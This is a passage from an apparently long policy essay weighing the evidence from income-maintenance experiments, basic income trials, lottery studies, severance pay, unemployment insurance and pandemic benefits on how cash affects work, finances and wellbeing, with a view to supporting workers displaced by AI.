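Researchers in the Seattle and Denver experiment assigned some families to three years of payments and others to five. In the original analysis, husbands in the five-year group eventually cut their hours by 13 percent, about twice the response of the three-year group in its second year. At the same point in the experiment, such as two years in, husbands and wives in the five-year group had also cut back more than those in the three-year group. Both groups had received payments for the same length of time by then, so the difference would have to come from how long they expected the payments to continue.

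That analysis also found that husbands took 2.4 years to reach 90 percent of their full response, wives 3.6 years and single mothers 4.5 years. A three-year trial would end before most of the women had fully adjusted.

The evidence for a gap between the three-year and five-year groups is weaker than it looks. About 60 percent of the households also took part in a job-training experiment, and the original analysts made strong assumptions about its effects. When Stephens (2007) relaxed those assumptions in *Are There Treatment Duration Differences in the Seattle and Denver Income Maintenance Experiments?*, the gap for men fell by more than half and was no longer statistically significant, and the gap for women almost vanished.

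This reanalysis removes the best experimental evidence that longer payments reduce work more, but it doesn't show that duration is unimportant. Five years is a small part of a working life. Two extra years of payments add only $76 a month to lifetime income in the table above, so even careful planners might have behaved much the same in both groups.

Partway through the experiment, the government promised about 150 Denver families 20 years of payments. This would have been a far better test of lasting payments, but the group was small and the government stopped paying them before the 20 years were up. Researchers found few significant differences between these families and the others.

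### A twelve-year income in Kenya

*Universal Basic Income* (Banerjee, Faye and colleagues, 2023) reports on a much longer commitment. The charity GiveDirectly, which has two of the researchers on its board, offered payments to every adult in 195 randomly chosen Kenyan villages. Another 100 villages received nothing. Adults in some villages were to receive $0.75 a day, paid monthly, for 12 years. In others they were to receive the same amount for two years, and in the rest about $500 at once.

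The researchers interviewed households shortly before the two-year payments ended. By then all three groups had received roughly the same amount of money, but only the 12-year group expected much more.

| Payment | Villages | Number of businesses | Business income after costs | Total hours worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly for 12 years | 44 | +14% | +52% | no significant change |
| Monthly for 2 years | 80 | +5% | +27% | no significant change |
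| Lump sum | 71 | +20% | +65% | no significant change |

People who received the 12-year payment did less paid farm work and spent more time on their own businesses, mostly small shops, so their total hours stayed about the same. Hours shifted similarly in the two-year villages, but fewer businesses opened there. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that many people needed a large sum to start a business and had no easy way to borrow or save it. Long-lasting payments made saving up worthwhile, and 12-year recipients put much more into neighborhood savings clubs.

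The difference between the 12-year and two-year groups could be due to chance. Chance alone would produce gaps of that size about one time in eight for the number of businesses and about one time in three for business income. There is stronger evidence that the two-year group did worse than the lump-sum group, at least for the number of businesses.

The trial gives some evidence that people plan around how long the money will last, but none that a longer payment makes them work less. However, a villager with a little land and no access to credit can put $500 to uses that a laid-off insurance clerk in Ohio probably can't. The clerk's main obstacle is finding an employer, and the income from a corner shop would not replace the lost salary. The interviews also took place less than two years into the 12 years of payments, before recipients could have made many of the decisions that a long income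 allows.

### Alaska's permanent dividend

Alaska has paid nearly all its residents, including children, a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. The dividend is the closest thing to a permanent universal income in the United States, but it is small. In 2019 it was $1,606, or $134 a month. That is close to the value of a three-year payment of $1,000 a month spread over 40 years, which is $122 a month.

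*The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (Jones and Marinescu, 2018) compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states whose labor markets had resembled Alaska's before the dividend began. It found no effect on the share of people with jobs, but part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. Some people may have cut their hours without leaving work.

The lack of an effect on employment suggests that small permanent payments don't reduce overall employment, but it is weak evidence about large ones, since $134 a month is too little to live on. The dividend also goes to everyone, and the extra spending may create jobs that offset some people's decision to work less. Alaska is the only treated state in the comparison, so unusual events in its oil economy could distort the result.

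### Lottery winners

Lottery prizes provide the best evidence from rich countries on how a large, lasting rise in unearned income affects work, because winners are chosen at random and some prizes are large enough to change a person's lifetime wealth.

Imbens, Rubin and Sacerdote (2001) surveyed people who had played the Massachusetts lottery in the 1980s. The state paid large prizes in yearly instalments over 20 years, so they closely resemble a long guaranteed income. Winners' earnings fell by about 11 cents for each dollar of yearly prize money, and by more among those aged 55 to 65. The survey covered only a few hundred people.

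Cesarini and colleagues (2017) used official earnings records for a much larger sample of Swedish lottery players. Winners' earnings fell at once by about 1 percent of the prize a year, or about $1,000 a year for a $100,000 prize, and stayed lower for at least a decade. In their model, people who win at age 20 give up 17 cents of lifetime earnings per dollar won, while those who win at 60 give up 4 cents.

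The US estimate from Golosov and colleagues (2023) is much larger. They used tax records and found that household earnings fell by about 50 cents for each extra dollar of annual unearned income. Earnings fell more in higher-income households.

Vivalt and colleagues consider the effect in their OpenResearch trial larger than the first two lottery estimates and smaller than the third, although the comparison is rough because the payments and samples differ. The effect should be well below all three estimates if short payments greatly understate the response to lasting ones. Since it isn't, there is another reason to doubt that people plan as far ahead as the lifetime-wealth argument assumes.

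Taken at face value, the lottery results suggest that a lasting $1,000 a month would reduce earnings by between $110 and $500 a month. But lottery players may differ from displaced workers in income and willingness to take risks. Most winners, like most participants in the German trial, also already have a job, so they are deciding whether to keep it rather than how hard to look for a new one.

### After the money stops

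In Seattle and Denver, as in the OpenResearch trial, the effect on work faded once the payments ended. Adults in the three-year group worked and earned about as much as the comparison group within two years of their last payment. A few years of cash did not seem to leave people unable or unwilling to return to work.

Price and Song followed the Seattle and Denver adults for four decades through Social Security records. After the experiment, recipients earned an average of $1,800 a year less than the comparison group, or about 7 percent of average earnings. Most of the gap appeared between ages 50 and 60. Recipients were also 6.3 percentage points more likely to apply for disability benefits, though not significantly more likely to receive them. The study found no significant effect on their children's earnings.

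Saved money cannot explain much of this. Recipients got about $2,700 a year in extra benefits for three or five years. Even if they had saved all of it, it would have covered an $1,800 annual loss for only four and a half to seven and a half years. Price and Song (2018), in a later version of *The Long-Term Effects of Cash Assistance*, suggest that recipients may have moved into different occupations. *Online Appendix for "The Long-Term Effects of Cash Assistance"* (2025) provides some support for this, showing that people from the three-year group ended up in jobs that required slightly less reasoning, mathematics and language skill.

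The $1,800 estimate does not deserve much weight. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about $160 to $3,400. The researchers could study only families with two or more children, and they confidently matched only 45 percent of the parents to their earnings records. Results from Denver alone, which avoid Seattle's flawed assignment, are similar but less precise. Still, none of the recent pilots could detect a harm that takes decades to appear.

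Gains can fade too. Long Beach, California, paid families $500 a month for a year, and the benefits began to dwindle within two months of the last payment, according to the city's evaluation. In Uganda, young people who received a one-time grant earned more for up to four years, but other people's earnings had largely caught up by the ninth year. GiveDirectly's *What we know so far about the long-term impacts of cash* (2026) reports that the difference reappeared among men in the twelfth year, during the pandemic, when those who had received grants were better able to keep their jobs and incomes. The grants' lasting value may therefore have been mostly as protection in a crisis. But the Ugandans had used the money to enter skilled trades that still had customers.

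The US programme In Her Hands paid low-income women in Georgia an average of $850 a month for 24 months, or $20,400 in total, and allows a randomized test of whether financial gains last. Brugger, Davis and Elliott's *In Her Hands* (2025) found that 28 percent of recipients had rainy-day savings, compared with 12 percent of the comparison group. About 36 percent of recipients could not afford a $400 emergency, compared with 60 percent of the comparison group.

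*Do Financial Gains Last?*, which the UBI piloters network (2026) describes in its newsletter, followed up with both groups about 18 months after the last payment. The study combined a survey and interviews with monthly credit records that began before the programme and continue for people who stop answering surveys. Credit records can show whether someone has fallen behind on debts, but not whether they have found work, so the study provides more evidence about the women's financial security than about their employment.

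### When the job loss is permanent

The senior Pennsylvania workers described earlier were still losing about a quarter of their old earnings five years after displacement. A three-year payment would have ended well before that. If AI removed their jobs and most of the jobs they could move to, they would lose income again when the payment ended, with less chance of making it up through work.

One of the more encouraging findings is that people in Seattle and Denver went back to work when their payments stopped, but employers there still wanted them. After a lasting fall in the demand for labor, ending a payment might do little to raise employment, since many of the people losing it would already have been looking for work.

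A permanent income would probably reduce work somewhat more than the pilots suggest, mainly because it would make some irreversible choices safer. A 58-year-old former bookkeeper might retire instead of retraining, and a 25-year-old might settle for part-time work and never build a career. No trial in a rich country has paid people long enough to measure such choices, and the lottery studies have conflicting results on how age affects the response.

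Much would also depend on whether people believed the payments would last. A government can call a payment permanent, but a later government can cut it. The Denver families were promised 20 years of payments and never received them in full. Displaced workers who expected a similar cut would have reason to keep looking for work and to save part of each payment. They might then behave like people in a pilot, at least for the first few years.

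## Cash for people who have lost their jobs

Most people in the US cash pilots were poor, and many had jobs. Someone who has just been laid off faces a different choice, whether to take the first job offered or keep looking. The best evidence on how money affects that choice comes from studies of severance pay and unemployment insurance.

### Why cash can lengthen a search

Cash can give people the means to wait for a better job, or it can simply reduce the pressure to find one.

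Suppose a laid-off clerk could get a $32,000 job within a month, while a $45,000 job would probably take three. Without savings she may have to take the worse job. If cash covers her rent and food for two more months, she can wait. Waiting costs her about $5,300 in pay, and she then earns $13,000 a year more for as long as the better job lasts. But the same cash might lead her to send half as many applications and start the $32,000 job two months later. In that case she has lost the $5,300 and has some free time and less worry to show for it. (All of these figures are invented.)

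Cash can give a worker who has lost her job free time and relief, which are worth something to her. But only using it to wait for a better job raises her later earnings, and so the taxes that help fund the cash. Researchers can tell whether cash mainly lets people wait by checking whether their next jobs pay more or last longer.

Severance pay is the most similar to unconditional cash, because people keep all of it however soon they find work. Unemployment insurance is less similar because benefits stop when people find work, which reduces their incentive to take a job (the substitution effect).

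### Severance pay in Austria and Norway

For jobs that began between 1981 and 2002, most private employers in Austria owed two months' pay to laid-off workers who had been in the job for at least three years, and nothing to those who fell even a day short. *Cash-on-Hand and Competing Models of Intertemporal Behavior* (Card, Chetty and Weber, 2006) used this cutoff for a regression discontinuity study of about 650,000 people who had lost their jobs.

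Severance pay reduced the rate at which people found work in the first 20 weeks by 8 to 12 percent and lengthened their time out of work by about eight days on average. Layoffs did not bunch just before the three-year cutoff for severance pay, which suggests that employers were not firing people early to avoid paying it. Workers just above the cutoff had earned slightly more than those just below it. Since better-paid Austrians tended to find work sooner, this difference would make the effect of severance pay look smaller than it was.

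The extra time did not lead to better jobs. Wages in the next job were no higher, the job lasted no longer, and the new employer was no larger. Card and colleagues conclude that people mostly searched less hard rather than held out for better pay.

The data rule out a wage gain of more than about 1 percent. But eight days' pay is only about 2 percent of a year's pay, so a lasting raise of 1 percent would make up for the lost pay in a little over two years. The data therefore can't quite rule out that workers eventually recovered that pay through higher wages, although the best estimate of the wage change is slightly below zero.

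The cost was also modest. Workers received about 61 days' pay and gave up about eight days' pay, or 13 cents per euro received. In the OpenResearch trial, participants' own incomes fell by a similar amount, 16 cents per dollar received, though the two programmes differ too much for the similarity to mean much.

*Mitigating Mobility Frictions* (Bekhtiar and Winter-Ebmer, 2026), a newer study of the same rule, found something closer to a benefit. Severance pay increased workers' mobility in finding their next jobs by around 8 to 12 percent, measured by distance and by moves between provinces. The increase came mostly from low-wage and low-skilled workers and was larger in regions with high unemployment. About a quarter of the workers in the sample took a job in a different province anyway, so an increase of this size would mean two or three more in every hundred.

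This suggests that some people can't afford to take a job far away, and that cash helps them do it. But Card and colleagues found no meaningful change in the share of people who took jobs in a different district. The newer study excludes people who returned to their old employer, which may explain part of the disagreement. In any case, moving would help a call-center worker much more if their town had lost its one large employer than if call centers were closing everywhere.

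Some Norwegian union agreements gave severance pay only to workers over 50. *Cash-on-Hand and the Duration of Job Search* (2012) found that a payment worth 1.2 months' earnings reduced the share of people back in work after a year by seven percentage points. This is a large effect for a small payment, perhaps because some people over 50 were deciding whether to work again at all. The effect was smaller for wealthier people, who could already afford to wait. If the same is true elsewhere, cash would change the behavior of a laid-off cleaner with no savings more than that of an engineer with a year's savings.

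### Longer and higher unemployment benefits

In Austria, people who had worked for at least three of the previous five years could claim unemployment benefits for 30 weeks instead of 20. Card and colleagues found that these people were 5 to 9 percent less likely to find work in any given week of the first 20, before they had received any extra money, evidently because they expected the longer benefits. Their next jobs were no better than those of people who could claim for only 20 weeks.

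Many other studies have estimated how much benefits prolong unemployment. In *Disemployment Effects of Unemployment Insurance*, Cohen and Ganong (2025) combined 57 of them. They found that researchers and journals were at least eight times more likely to publish statistically significant results than insignificant ones, so the published average exaggerates the effect. Cohen and Ganong corrected for this, then predicted how unemployment would respond to benefits in different places.

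| | Share of pay replaced | Maximum weeks | Longer spell if benefits are 10% higher | Longer spell if benefits last 10% longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | 33% | 12 | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| Typical US state | 43.5% | 26 | 3.4% | 2.3% |
| France | 68% | 104 | 5.2% | 8.0% |

If a typical state extended benefits from 26 weeks to 39, someone who would have claimed for 16 weeks would claim for about 18. The French figure for longer benefits is much more alarming, and it matters because people displaced by AI might need support for years. But that figure depends heavily on studies of one Norwegian reform, which affected people who could already claim for more than three and a half years. When Cohen and Ganong left out those studies, the existing length of benefits made much less difference.

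The evidence on whether longer benefits lead to better jobs is mixed. Vivalt and colleagues cite three studies that found an improvement and three that found none. Like the rest of this research, these studies are mostly European. I would give more weight to the finding of no improvement, because the Austrian severance study, which is among the most precise, supports it. Longer benefits are unlikely to improve jobs enough to justify long searches in general.

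The stronger argument for longer benefits is that they protect people's living standards. Ganong and Noel (2019), in *Consumer Spending During Unemployment*, found that household spending stays depressed after benefits run out. They estimate that extending benefits does four times as much to steady people's spending as raising them. This supports spreading support over a longer period if displaced workers take longer to find work. Wage insurance is an alternative that pays people after they take a job.

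In OpenResearch's trial of unconditional cash, spells out of work averaged 7.8 months in the comparison group. Receiving $1,000 a month lengthened them by 0.8 months, or about 10 percent. Vivalt and colleagues consider this increase small compared with the effects of longer unemployment benefits. One likely reason is that recipients kept the cash when they found a job. But these spells include people who weren't looking for work.

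### Finland's trial with unemployed people

Finland tested a basic income on people who were unemployed when the trial began. In December 2016 its social insurance agency randomly chose 2,000 people from about 175,000 who were receiving the minimum unemployment benefit. Participation was mandatory, and for the next two years the agency paid each of them 560 euros a month, tax-free.

The payment was about equal to the benefit it replaced. Recipients had no more money than before while they were out of work, but they no longer had to look for a job, and they kept the payment if they found one. The trial therefore mostly tested the substitution effect. *Removing Welfare Traps* (Verho, Hämäläinen and Kanninen, 2021) reports that the average person in the comparison group would have kept only about 690 euros of a 2,000-euro monthly wage after taxes and lost benefits, while a recipient would have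 kept about 1,150 euros.

That is a large increase in the reward for working, but it had little effect in the first year. Recipients worked 1.5 days more than the comparison group, which averaged 49 days, and the difference could easily be due to chance. They earned 9 euros more over the whole year.

In the second year recipients worked 6.6 days more, compared with an average of 77, a statistically significant difference. But in January 2018 the government introduced an "activation model" that cut unemployment benefits by 4.65 percent for three months if a claimant had not worked at least 18 hours or spent five days in an employment programme during the previous three months. The cut applied to the comparison group's whole benefit, but for recipients it applied only to any top-up they claimed beyond the basic income.

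One might expect the rule to push the comparison group into work and so hide part of the basic income's effect. Hämäläinen and Verho (2020), in *Activation model made evaluating the basic income experiment more complicated*, think this is unlikely. The comparison group spent more time in employment programmes, which did little to help people find ordinary jobs, and more often took occasional work that paid too little to count in the trial's measure. The rule may therefore have widened the gap. Recipients may also simply have needed more than a year to respond. Hämäläinen and Verho put the effect of the basic income at between 1.5 and 6 days a year, and admit that nobody will ever know how much of the second-year gap it caused. (The 6 comes from the period the researchers had chosen in advance, November 2017 to October 2018.)

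The Finnish trial is more informative about the effect of attaching conditions to support. Recipients spent 11 percent fewer days in employment programmes in the first year, a small drop given critics' worry that people on unconditional support will stop looking for work. Money was probably a large part of why they kept attending, since Finland pays extra to people who attend, and parents had to stay registered as jobseekers to claim the supplement for their children.

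Recipients also reported better mental wellbeing and more confidence in their finances. This is weak evidence, because only 31 percent of recipients and 20 percent of the comparison group answered the survey, according to the Finnish Ministry of Social Affairs and Health's *Results of the basic income experiment* (2020).

The trial left out most people resembling workers newly displaced by AI. Finns with a recent work record who belong to an unemployment fund get a higher benefit linked to their old pay, and the trial excluded them. The average participant had worked only 24 days in 2016. A third had no more than a basic education, and 16 percent had a recorded disability. Many of them probably struggled mainly because no employer wanted to hire them, and a better reward for working would not change that. AI could put more skilled people in the same position, but the trial can't show how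 they would respond in their first years out of work.

### The pandemic benefits

The closest precedent for fast, broad job loss is the spring of 2020. Between early March and June, the number of Americans claiming unemployment benefits rose 15-fold. Congress opened benefits to many self-employed and gig workers. It also added $600 a week to every claimant's benefit from April to the end of July, but then failed to agree on an extension. A $300 weekly supplement ran from January 2021 until early September, although several states ended it in June.

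The supplements cost nearly half a trillion dollars. While the $600 supplement lasted, most claimants received more than their old jobs had paid. That is about as strong a test as any government is likely to run of whether generous support stops people working.

*Spending and Job-Finding Impacts of Expanded Unemployment Benefits* (Ganong, Greig and colleagues, 2022) uses weekly account data from JPMorgan Chase customers, covering about 1.5 million spells on benefits. Households normally spend less when someone loses a job, but in the spring of 2020 unemployed households spent more, while people who still had jobs cut back. Unemployed households also saved some of their benefits, and their bank balances rose well above the usual level.

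The effect on job-finding was small. The job-finding rate had already collapsed a month before the $600 supplement began, and it rose only slightly when the supplement ended. Everyone got the same amount, which was much larger relative to a cashier's pay than to a manager's, so Ganong and colleagues could also compare people whose benefits rose by different proportions. Both methods gave similar results. A 10 percent rise in benefits lengthened unemployment by 0.6 to 1.1 percent under the $600 supplement, and by 1 to 2.2 percent under the $300 one. Cohen and Ganong predict 3.4 percent for a typical US state in normal times.

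Ganong and colleagues estimate that the supplements explain about 5 percent of the shortfall in employment and more than 20 percent of the recovery in spending.

#### What would carry over to AI

Ganong and colleagues attribute about half of the unusually weak effect on job-finding to the supplements being temporary and coming when jobs were scarce. They expect this to hold in other recessions. The rest came from conditions specific to the pandemic, above all that businesses recalled many of their old workers when they reopened. Workers who expected to be recalled had little reason to search, with or without the extra $600.

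The crucial difference from permanent displacement by AI is that the jobs lost in 2020 came back. Most people who lost work that year needed money until their industry reopened, not a new occupation, and few had to decide whether to accept a permanent pay cut. A bookkeeper whose employer has automated her work will not be recalled, so how hard she searches for work matters more.

If AI made jobs scarce, one of the conditions that weakened the effect of benefits on job finding in 2020 would return. When jobs are scarce, a person who searches less hard leaves a vacancy for others, so total employment may fall by less than that person's chance of finding work. Cohen and Ganong compared studies of individual claimants with five studies in which benefits changed for a whole labor market. They found no difference, but the comparison was too imprecise to rule out a modest one in either direction.

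The pandemic benefits were also short-lived, and aid for AI job loss probably would not be. People have little reason to turn down a permanent job for four months of very generous benefits, but they would have more reason if the benefits lasted for years. I therefore doubt that the pandemic estimates are a good guide to a lasting programme that takes the money away when people start work, though they are reassuring about a short emergency supplement.

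Even a short supplement can leave people badly prepared for its end. In 2020, claimants cut their spending only when the $600 weekly supplement stopped, although the end date was in the law. Many of them soon had a job again, but a displaced worker who behaved the same way would face the full loss of income later, with less saved than if they had planned ahead.

#### Late payments and fraud

State agencies could not keep up with the claims, so among people whose pay stopped at the end of March, some received their first benefit in early April and others at the end of May. Ganong and colleagues used these delays as a natural experiment. Spending jumped in the week the money arrived, and households spent about 42 cents of each benefit dollar within a month. People who waited eventually got back pay, but it came too late to buy food and other necessities during the wait. The Congressional Research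 Service's *How Did COVID-19 Unemployment Insurance Benefits Impact Consumer Spending and Employment?* cites research showing that unemployed people without benefits were more likely to report trouble affording food, housing and household expenses.

The rush also raised concerns about fraud. An agency with 15 times the usual number of claimants cannot check each claim properly without paying late, and paying quickly lets more false claims through. Opening the system to gig workers made checking harder, because they have no employer to confirm their earnings or that their work has ended. Even so, Equitable Growth (2022), a US research organisation, judges that the share of unemployed people who eventually got help was very good by past standards, although access differed by race, ethnicity and gender in some states.

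AI is unlikely to multiply claims by 15 in three months. A slower rise would be easier for agencies to process, but more people might use up their benefits before finding work. Faster computers and more staff would have fixed much of what went wrong in 2020, but they would not help someone whose 26 weeks of benefits have run out.

### How much of a salary $1,000 replaces

The pandemic supplement could exceed people's old pay because job losses were concentrated in low-paid industries such as retail and restaurants. AI may displace people who earn much more, and a flat payment replaces a smaller share of a higher salary.

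| Lost salary | Replaced by $1,000 a month | Replaced by $600 a week | Monthly payment needed to replace half |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | 40% | 104% | $1,250 |
| $60,000 | 20% | 52% | $2,500 |
| $120,000 | 10% | 26% | $5,000 |

These figures ignore taxes and any regular unemployment benefits. Someone who lost a $30,000 job might get by for a while on $1,000 a month and a partner's wages. For someone who lost a $120,000 job and has a mortgage based on that salary, the same payment might not cover the interest.

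Unemployment insurance replaces a share of the old wage, usually up to a maximum. At the average US rate of 43.5 percent, a worker who lost a $60,000 job would receive about $13,000 over 26 weeks, slightly more than a year of $1,000 monthly payments. A worker who lost a $30,000 job would receive about $6,500, roughly half as much as the cash. For someone who is jobless for a full year, the two are worth the same at a salary of about $55,000. If the worker finds a job after three months, only the cash payments continue.

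A flat payment is much better at covering a pay cut. Five years on, the displaced workers in Washington State described earlier still earned 16 percent less than similar workers. For someone on $60,000, that loss is $9,600 a year, and $12,000 in cash would more than cover it. For someone on $120,000, the payment would cover a little over 60 percent of the loss. But a universal payment would also give $12,000 to people who had lost nothing, so it is an expensive way to insure against pay cuts.

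A payment that replaces 10 percent of a former manager's salary is unlikely to discourage her from looking for a job, but it also gives her little protection. A government could protect her by raising the payment to $5,000 a month, but the same payment would be twice what a worker on $30,000 a year had earned, and could discourage that worker from looking for a job.

### Insurance first, or cash?

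The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* argues for repairing unemployment insurance instead of creating a new program. Nobody knows which occupations AI will affect, but unemployment insurance already covers most of them, so the government doesn't have to guess. The essay cites the prediction a decade ago that AI would replace radiologists. Special subsidies for them would have been wasted, because they are now in greater demand than ever.

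I find this persuasive for workers who have a solid employment record and can find another job within a few months, but less so for people whom insurance leaves out, such as new graduates and most freelancers. One reader of the essay objected that if no jobs were left, the government would have to remove the time limit, then the requirement to apply for jobs, and then the work-history rule, leaving a basic income. That is right about the extreme case, but a government can extend benefits in a bad year without committing to all of that.

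*Resilient by Design* proposes giving displaced workers longer unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance, and giving everyone a small cash payment that the government could increase if jobs became scarce across the economy. One practical advantage is that the payment system would already exist when it was needed, unlike the programme for gig workers in 2020. The government would still have to decide when a long slump had become a permanent shortage of work, and it would probably decide late.

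### The AI Dividend

In March 2026 two US nonprofits, What We Will and the AI Commons Project, began paying cash to people who had lost work to AI, through a programme called the AI Dividend. What We Will campaigns for tech workers, and the AI Commons Project belongs to the Fund for Guaranteed Income, according to the technology site Gizmodo.

Accounts of the programme's terms differ. An early report, quoted by the Basic Income Earth Network (BIEN, 2026), described a "no-strings" payment of $1,000 a month for a year to between 25 and 50 people. Business Insider's *A tech worker coalition is piloting a basic income program for AI* (2026), published two months later, described up to $1,000 a month for nearly 50 people, along with training and mentoring. It quoted Nicholas Salazar, who runs the Fund for Guaranteed Income, as saying the programme is "conditional" and lasts six to twelve months.

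The two descriptions conflict less than they seem to. Salazar called the programme conditional because it is only for workers displaced by AI, and he did not say that recipients must spend the money in a particular way. They may face no further conditions once accepted. It is unclear from his words whether someone who skipped the training would still be paid. Either way, the programme is not a basic income by BIEN's definition, and Salazar distinguishes it from one.

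The budget may explain the other differences. The organisers started with $300,000, exactly enough to pay 25 people $1,000 a month for a year. The same sum would pay 50 people $1,000 a month for six months, or $500 a month for a year. The organisers hope to distribute $3 million, enough to pay 250 people $1,000 a month for a year, but they planned to raise it by pressing the big AI companies to contribute.

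A programme this small can't show whether cash helps displaced workers find jobs. Suppose the organisers had used a lottery to choose 50 recipients and a comparison group of 50, and half of each group would normally find work within a year. The difference between the groups would have a standard error of 10 percentage points, so cash would have to change employment by about 20 points, five times the effect in the OpenResearch trial, to be distinguishable from chance. De Boer reports in *Laid Off by AI?* that the organisers actually select people on a rolling basis from surveys about how AI has affected them, and none of these accounts mentions a comparison group. If many recipients find work, the training, the mentoring or an improving job market could be the reason.

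The programme could still be useful as a test of how to administer such aid. Someone has to decide whether AI caused an applicant's troubles, and the organisers accept people who have lost pay or opportunities as well as jobs. One recipient, Dean Grey, was a trucker before he attended several coding bootcamps and got a short tech contract. When it ended, he sent hundreds of applications without finding another job. AI may have closed off the entry-level work he wanted, or he may have been competing with too many other bootcamp graduates. A public programme would need a rule for cases like his, and 50 detailed histories could help officials write one.

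The organisers plan to track recipients through 2027. They could learn how long the money lasts, what people give up when it ends, and whether the payments reduce other benefits. They could also record how many recipients had been refused unemployment insurance, and why. That would be more useful than another small estimate of the effect on employment, because it would show which displaced workers unemployment insurance doesn't cover.

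## What cash does for finances, health and wellbeing

Cash can replace a displaced worker's lost salary, but not the job's nonmonetary benefits. Researchers disagree about how much of the harm from job loss the money could prevent.

### How recipients used the money

The OpenResearch payment of $1,000 a month raised measured household spending by about $310 a month, as Bartik, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) found in *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Consumption and Household Balance Sheets*. More than half of that went on food ($65), rent ($52) and transport ($49), according to OpenResearch. Gifts and loans to relatives and charities rose by $22, or 25 percent, which was the largest percentage increase.

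Even after allowing for the fall in earnings, about half of the money is unaccounted for. Bartik and colleagues could trace only 33 cents of each extra dollar to higher spending, and they think most of the missing money is spending that participants did not report. Their latest estimates, which adjust for this, imply that households spent between 56 and 74 cents of each dollar.

Recipients built up between $1,000 and $2,300 more in financial assets than the comparison group, but they also borrowed more, largely for cars. Their credit scores rose by six points, but missed payments and bankruptcies did not fall. After 18 months, households in the Compton trial were spending less than their comparison group and may have been paying down debt instead, according to the Jain Family Institute's *Household Responses to Guaranteed Income*.

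OpenResearch recipients' spending also varied less from month to month, which is probably the financial result that matters most for displaced workers. But at the start of the study, participants' median net worth was about zero, and 39 percent had less than $100 in savings. A displaced office worker is likely to have more savings but a larger rent or mortgage, and would probably use the same cash to meet existing commitments. Some OpenResearch recipients instead took on new commitments, such as a higher rent or a car loan, which could outlast the cash transfers.

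### Stress and health

In the first year, recipients reported less stress and mental distress than the comparison group and had less trouble affording food. Stress fell by almost a tenth of a standard deviation, according to Miller, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) in *Does Income Affect Health?* (A standard deviation is roughly the typical gap between one person's score and the average.) By the second year the differences in stress and distress had disappeared, and by the end of the programme recipients were no better able to meet their food needs than the comparison group. In the third year recipients reported slightly more stress than the comparison group, though this could be chance.

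Averaged over the three years, with more weight on the later ones, the data rule out an improvement in mental health of more than 0.03 standard deviations. They also rule out all but a tiny improvement in self-reported physical health. Blood tests on about 1,200 participants found no benefit either, although most samples came from the months after payments stopped.

Recipients used more medical care. They spent about $20 a month more on it, and the share who had visited an emergency department in the past year rose by 2.6 percentage points, or about 11 percent. They may have been better able to afford treatment, or they may have had more emergencies. In Chelsea's pilot, which paid less, recipients made fewer hospital and emergency visits than the comparison group.

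These results are weak evidence about older workers. Participants were 30 on average, an age when few people are seriously ill. So few died that the data are consistent with anything from no benefit to a fall of more than three-quarters in the death rate. Miller and colleagues also cannot tell whether cash would prevent the health damage that follows a layoff, because they did not select people who had just been laid off.

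### Why the first-year gains faded

People may have got used to the money. In *Escaping hedonic adaptation is hard*, a forum post about the trial she helped to run, Vivalt considers this a very strong possible explanation because so many other studies of wellbeing find the same pattern. She also stresses that the trial can't confirm it.

The main rival explanation is the pandemic. The first year of payments ran from November 2020 to October 2021, when cash may have relieved more stress than usual. Miller and colleagues warn that the results from that year may not apply in normal times.

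A smaller trial in Stockton, California, counts against the simplest version of this explanation, that the pandemic made cash more helpful. It paid 131 people $500 a month from February 2019 to January 2021, according to *Impact of Guaranteed Income on Health, Finances, and Agency* (2023), so the pandemic came in its second year. The gains in health and financial stability were much weaker during the pandemic, CalMatters (2023) reported. Adaptation would explain why the gains in both trials came mainly in the first year, even though the pandemic hit one early and the other late. But $500 a month may also have been too little to offset the disruption of 2020, and the trial was small.

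As incomes rose, the OpenResearch payment also fell from about 38 percent of comparison households' earnings at the start to about 24 percent during the trial. If this is why the gains faded, they might last longer for displaced workers whose pay did not recover.

Some recipients may have overcommitted themselves. Vivalt notes that almost everyone who left a job expected to find another acceptable one within six months, but only about a third did. Relatives may also have asked for more help over time. A reporter who followed one recipient in a Bay Area pilot told Marketplace that, within three months, the recipient was supporting her mother and sister as well as her son (*Could UBI help in a time of job disruptions from AI?*, 2026). The approaching end of the payments may have added to stress in the third year, but it is a poor explanation for gains that had disappeared by the second year.

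#### The German exception

The German trial paid recipients 1,200 euros a month for three years. Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues (2025), in *Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency*, found that mental health improved by 0.31 standard deviations and life satisfaction by 0.43. Both effects stayed roughly constant during the programme, and most of the overall gain remained 18 months after it ended. But recipients' satisfaction with their income declined over time, so they may have adapted to the money itself while still benefiting from what it let them do. For example, they slept more and saw friends for 1.3 hours more a week.

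Bohmann and colleagues think that control over the money explains much of the difference from the American trial. Every German participant lived alone at the start, whereas OpenResearch households had about three members, so their payments came to only about $320 a month per person. The German recipients also saved about a third of their payments, or roughly 14,400 euros each by the end, so they had less reason to dread the payments ending. Germany's broader health insurance and welfare system may have helped too.

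The German results depend on self-reports from 107 recipients. The organisers had advertised the payments, so people in the comparison group knew what they had missed, and disappointment could have led them to rate their lives lower. Bohmann and colleagues consider this unlikely. OpenResearch avoided the problem by telling applicants only that they might receive "$50 per month or more". The German effects are so large and persistent that disappointment is unlikely to explain all of them, but the true effects could be smaller than reported.

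#### After a job loss

People do not seem to adapt to unemployment the way they may adapt to extra money. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, September 2026), a review by researchers at Google DeepMind, reports that unemployment's effects on wellbeing get worse the longer it lasts. Preventing a fall in income may therefore do more lasting good than adding to a stable income. The review cites studies finding that more generous unemployment benefits in US states reduced the effect of unemployment on suicide risk and self-reported health. It also cites a finding that plant closures raised depression almost four times as much among American workers as among Europeans, who generally have stronger safety nets, though the two groups also differ in their attitudes to work.

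The Economic Security Project, which supports guaranteed income, similarly argues in *Right on Time* (2026) that cash has its largest effects during life transitions, when income is unstable. That is plausible for job loss, but the fading gains in the OpenResearch trial neither support nor refute it.

### People with irregular earnings

Freelancers and gig workers often have no unemployment insurance, and some displaced workers would probably take up this kind of work. A pilot in Ann Arbor, Michigan, paid 100 self-employed or gig workers $528 a month for two years, ending in December 2025. Another 100 received $25 a month to take part in the research. All 200 had household incomes of no more than 225 percent of the federal poverty line.

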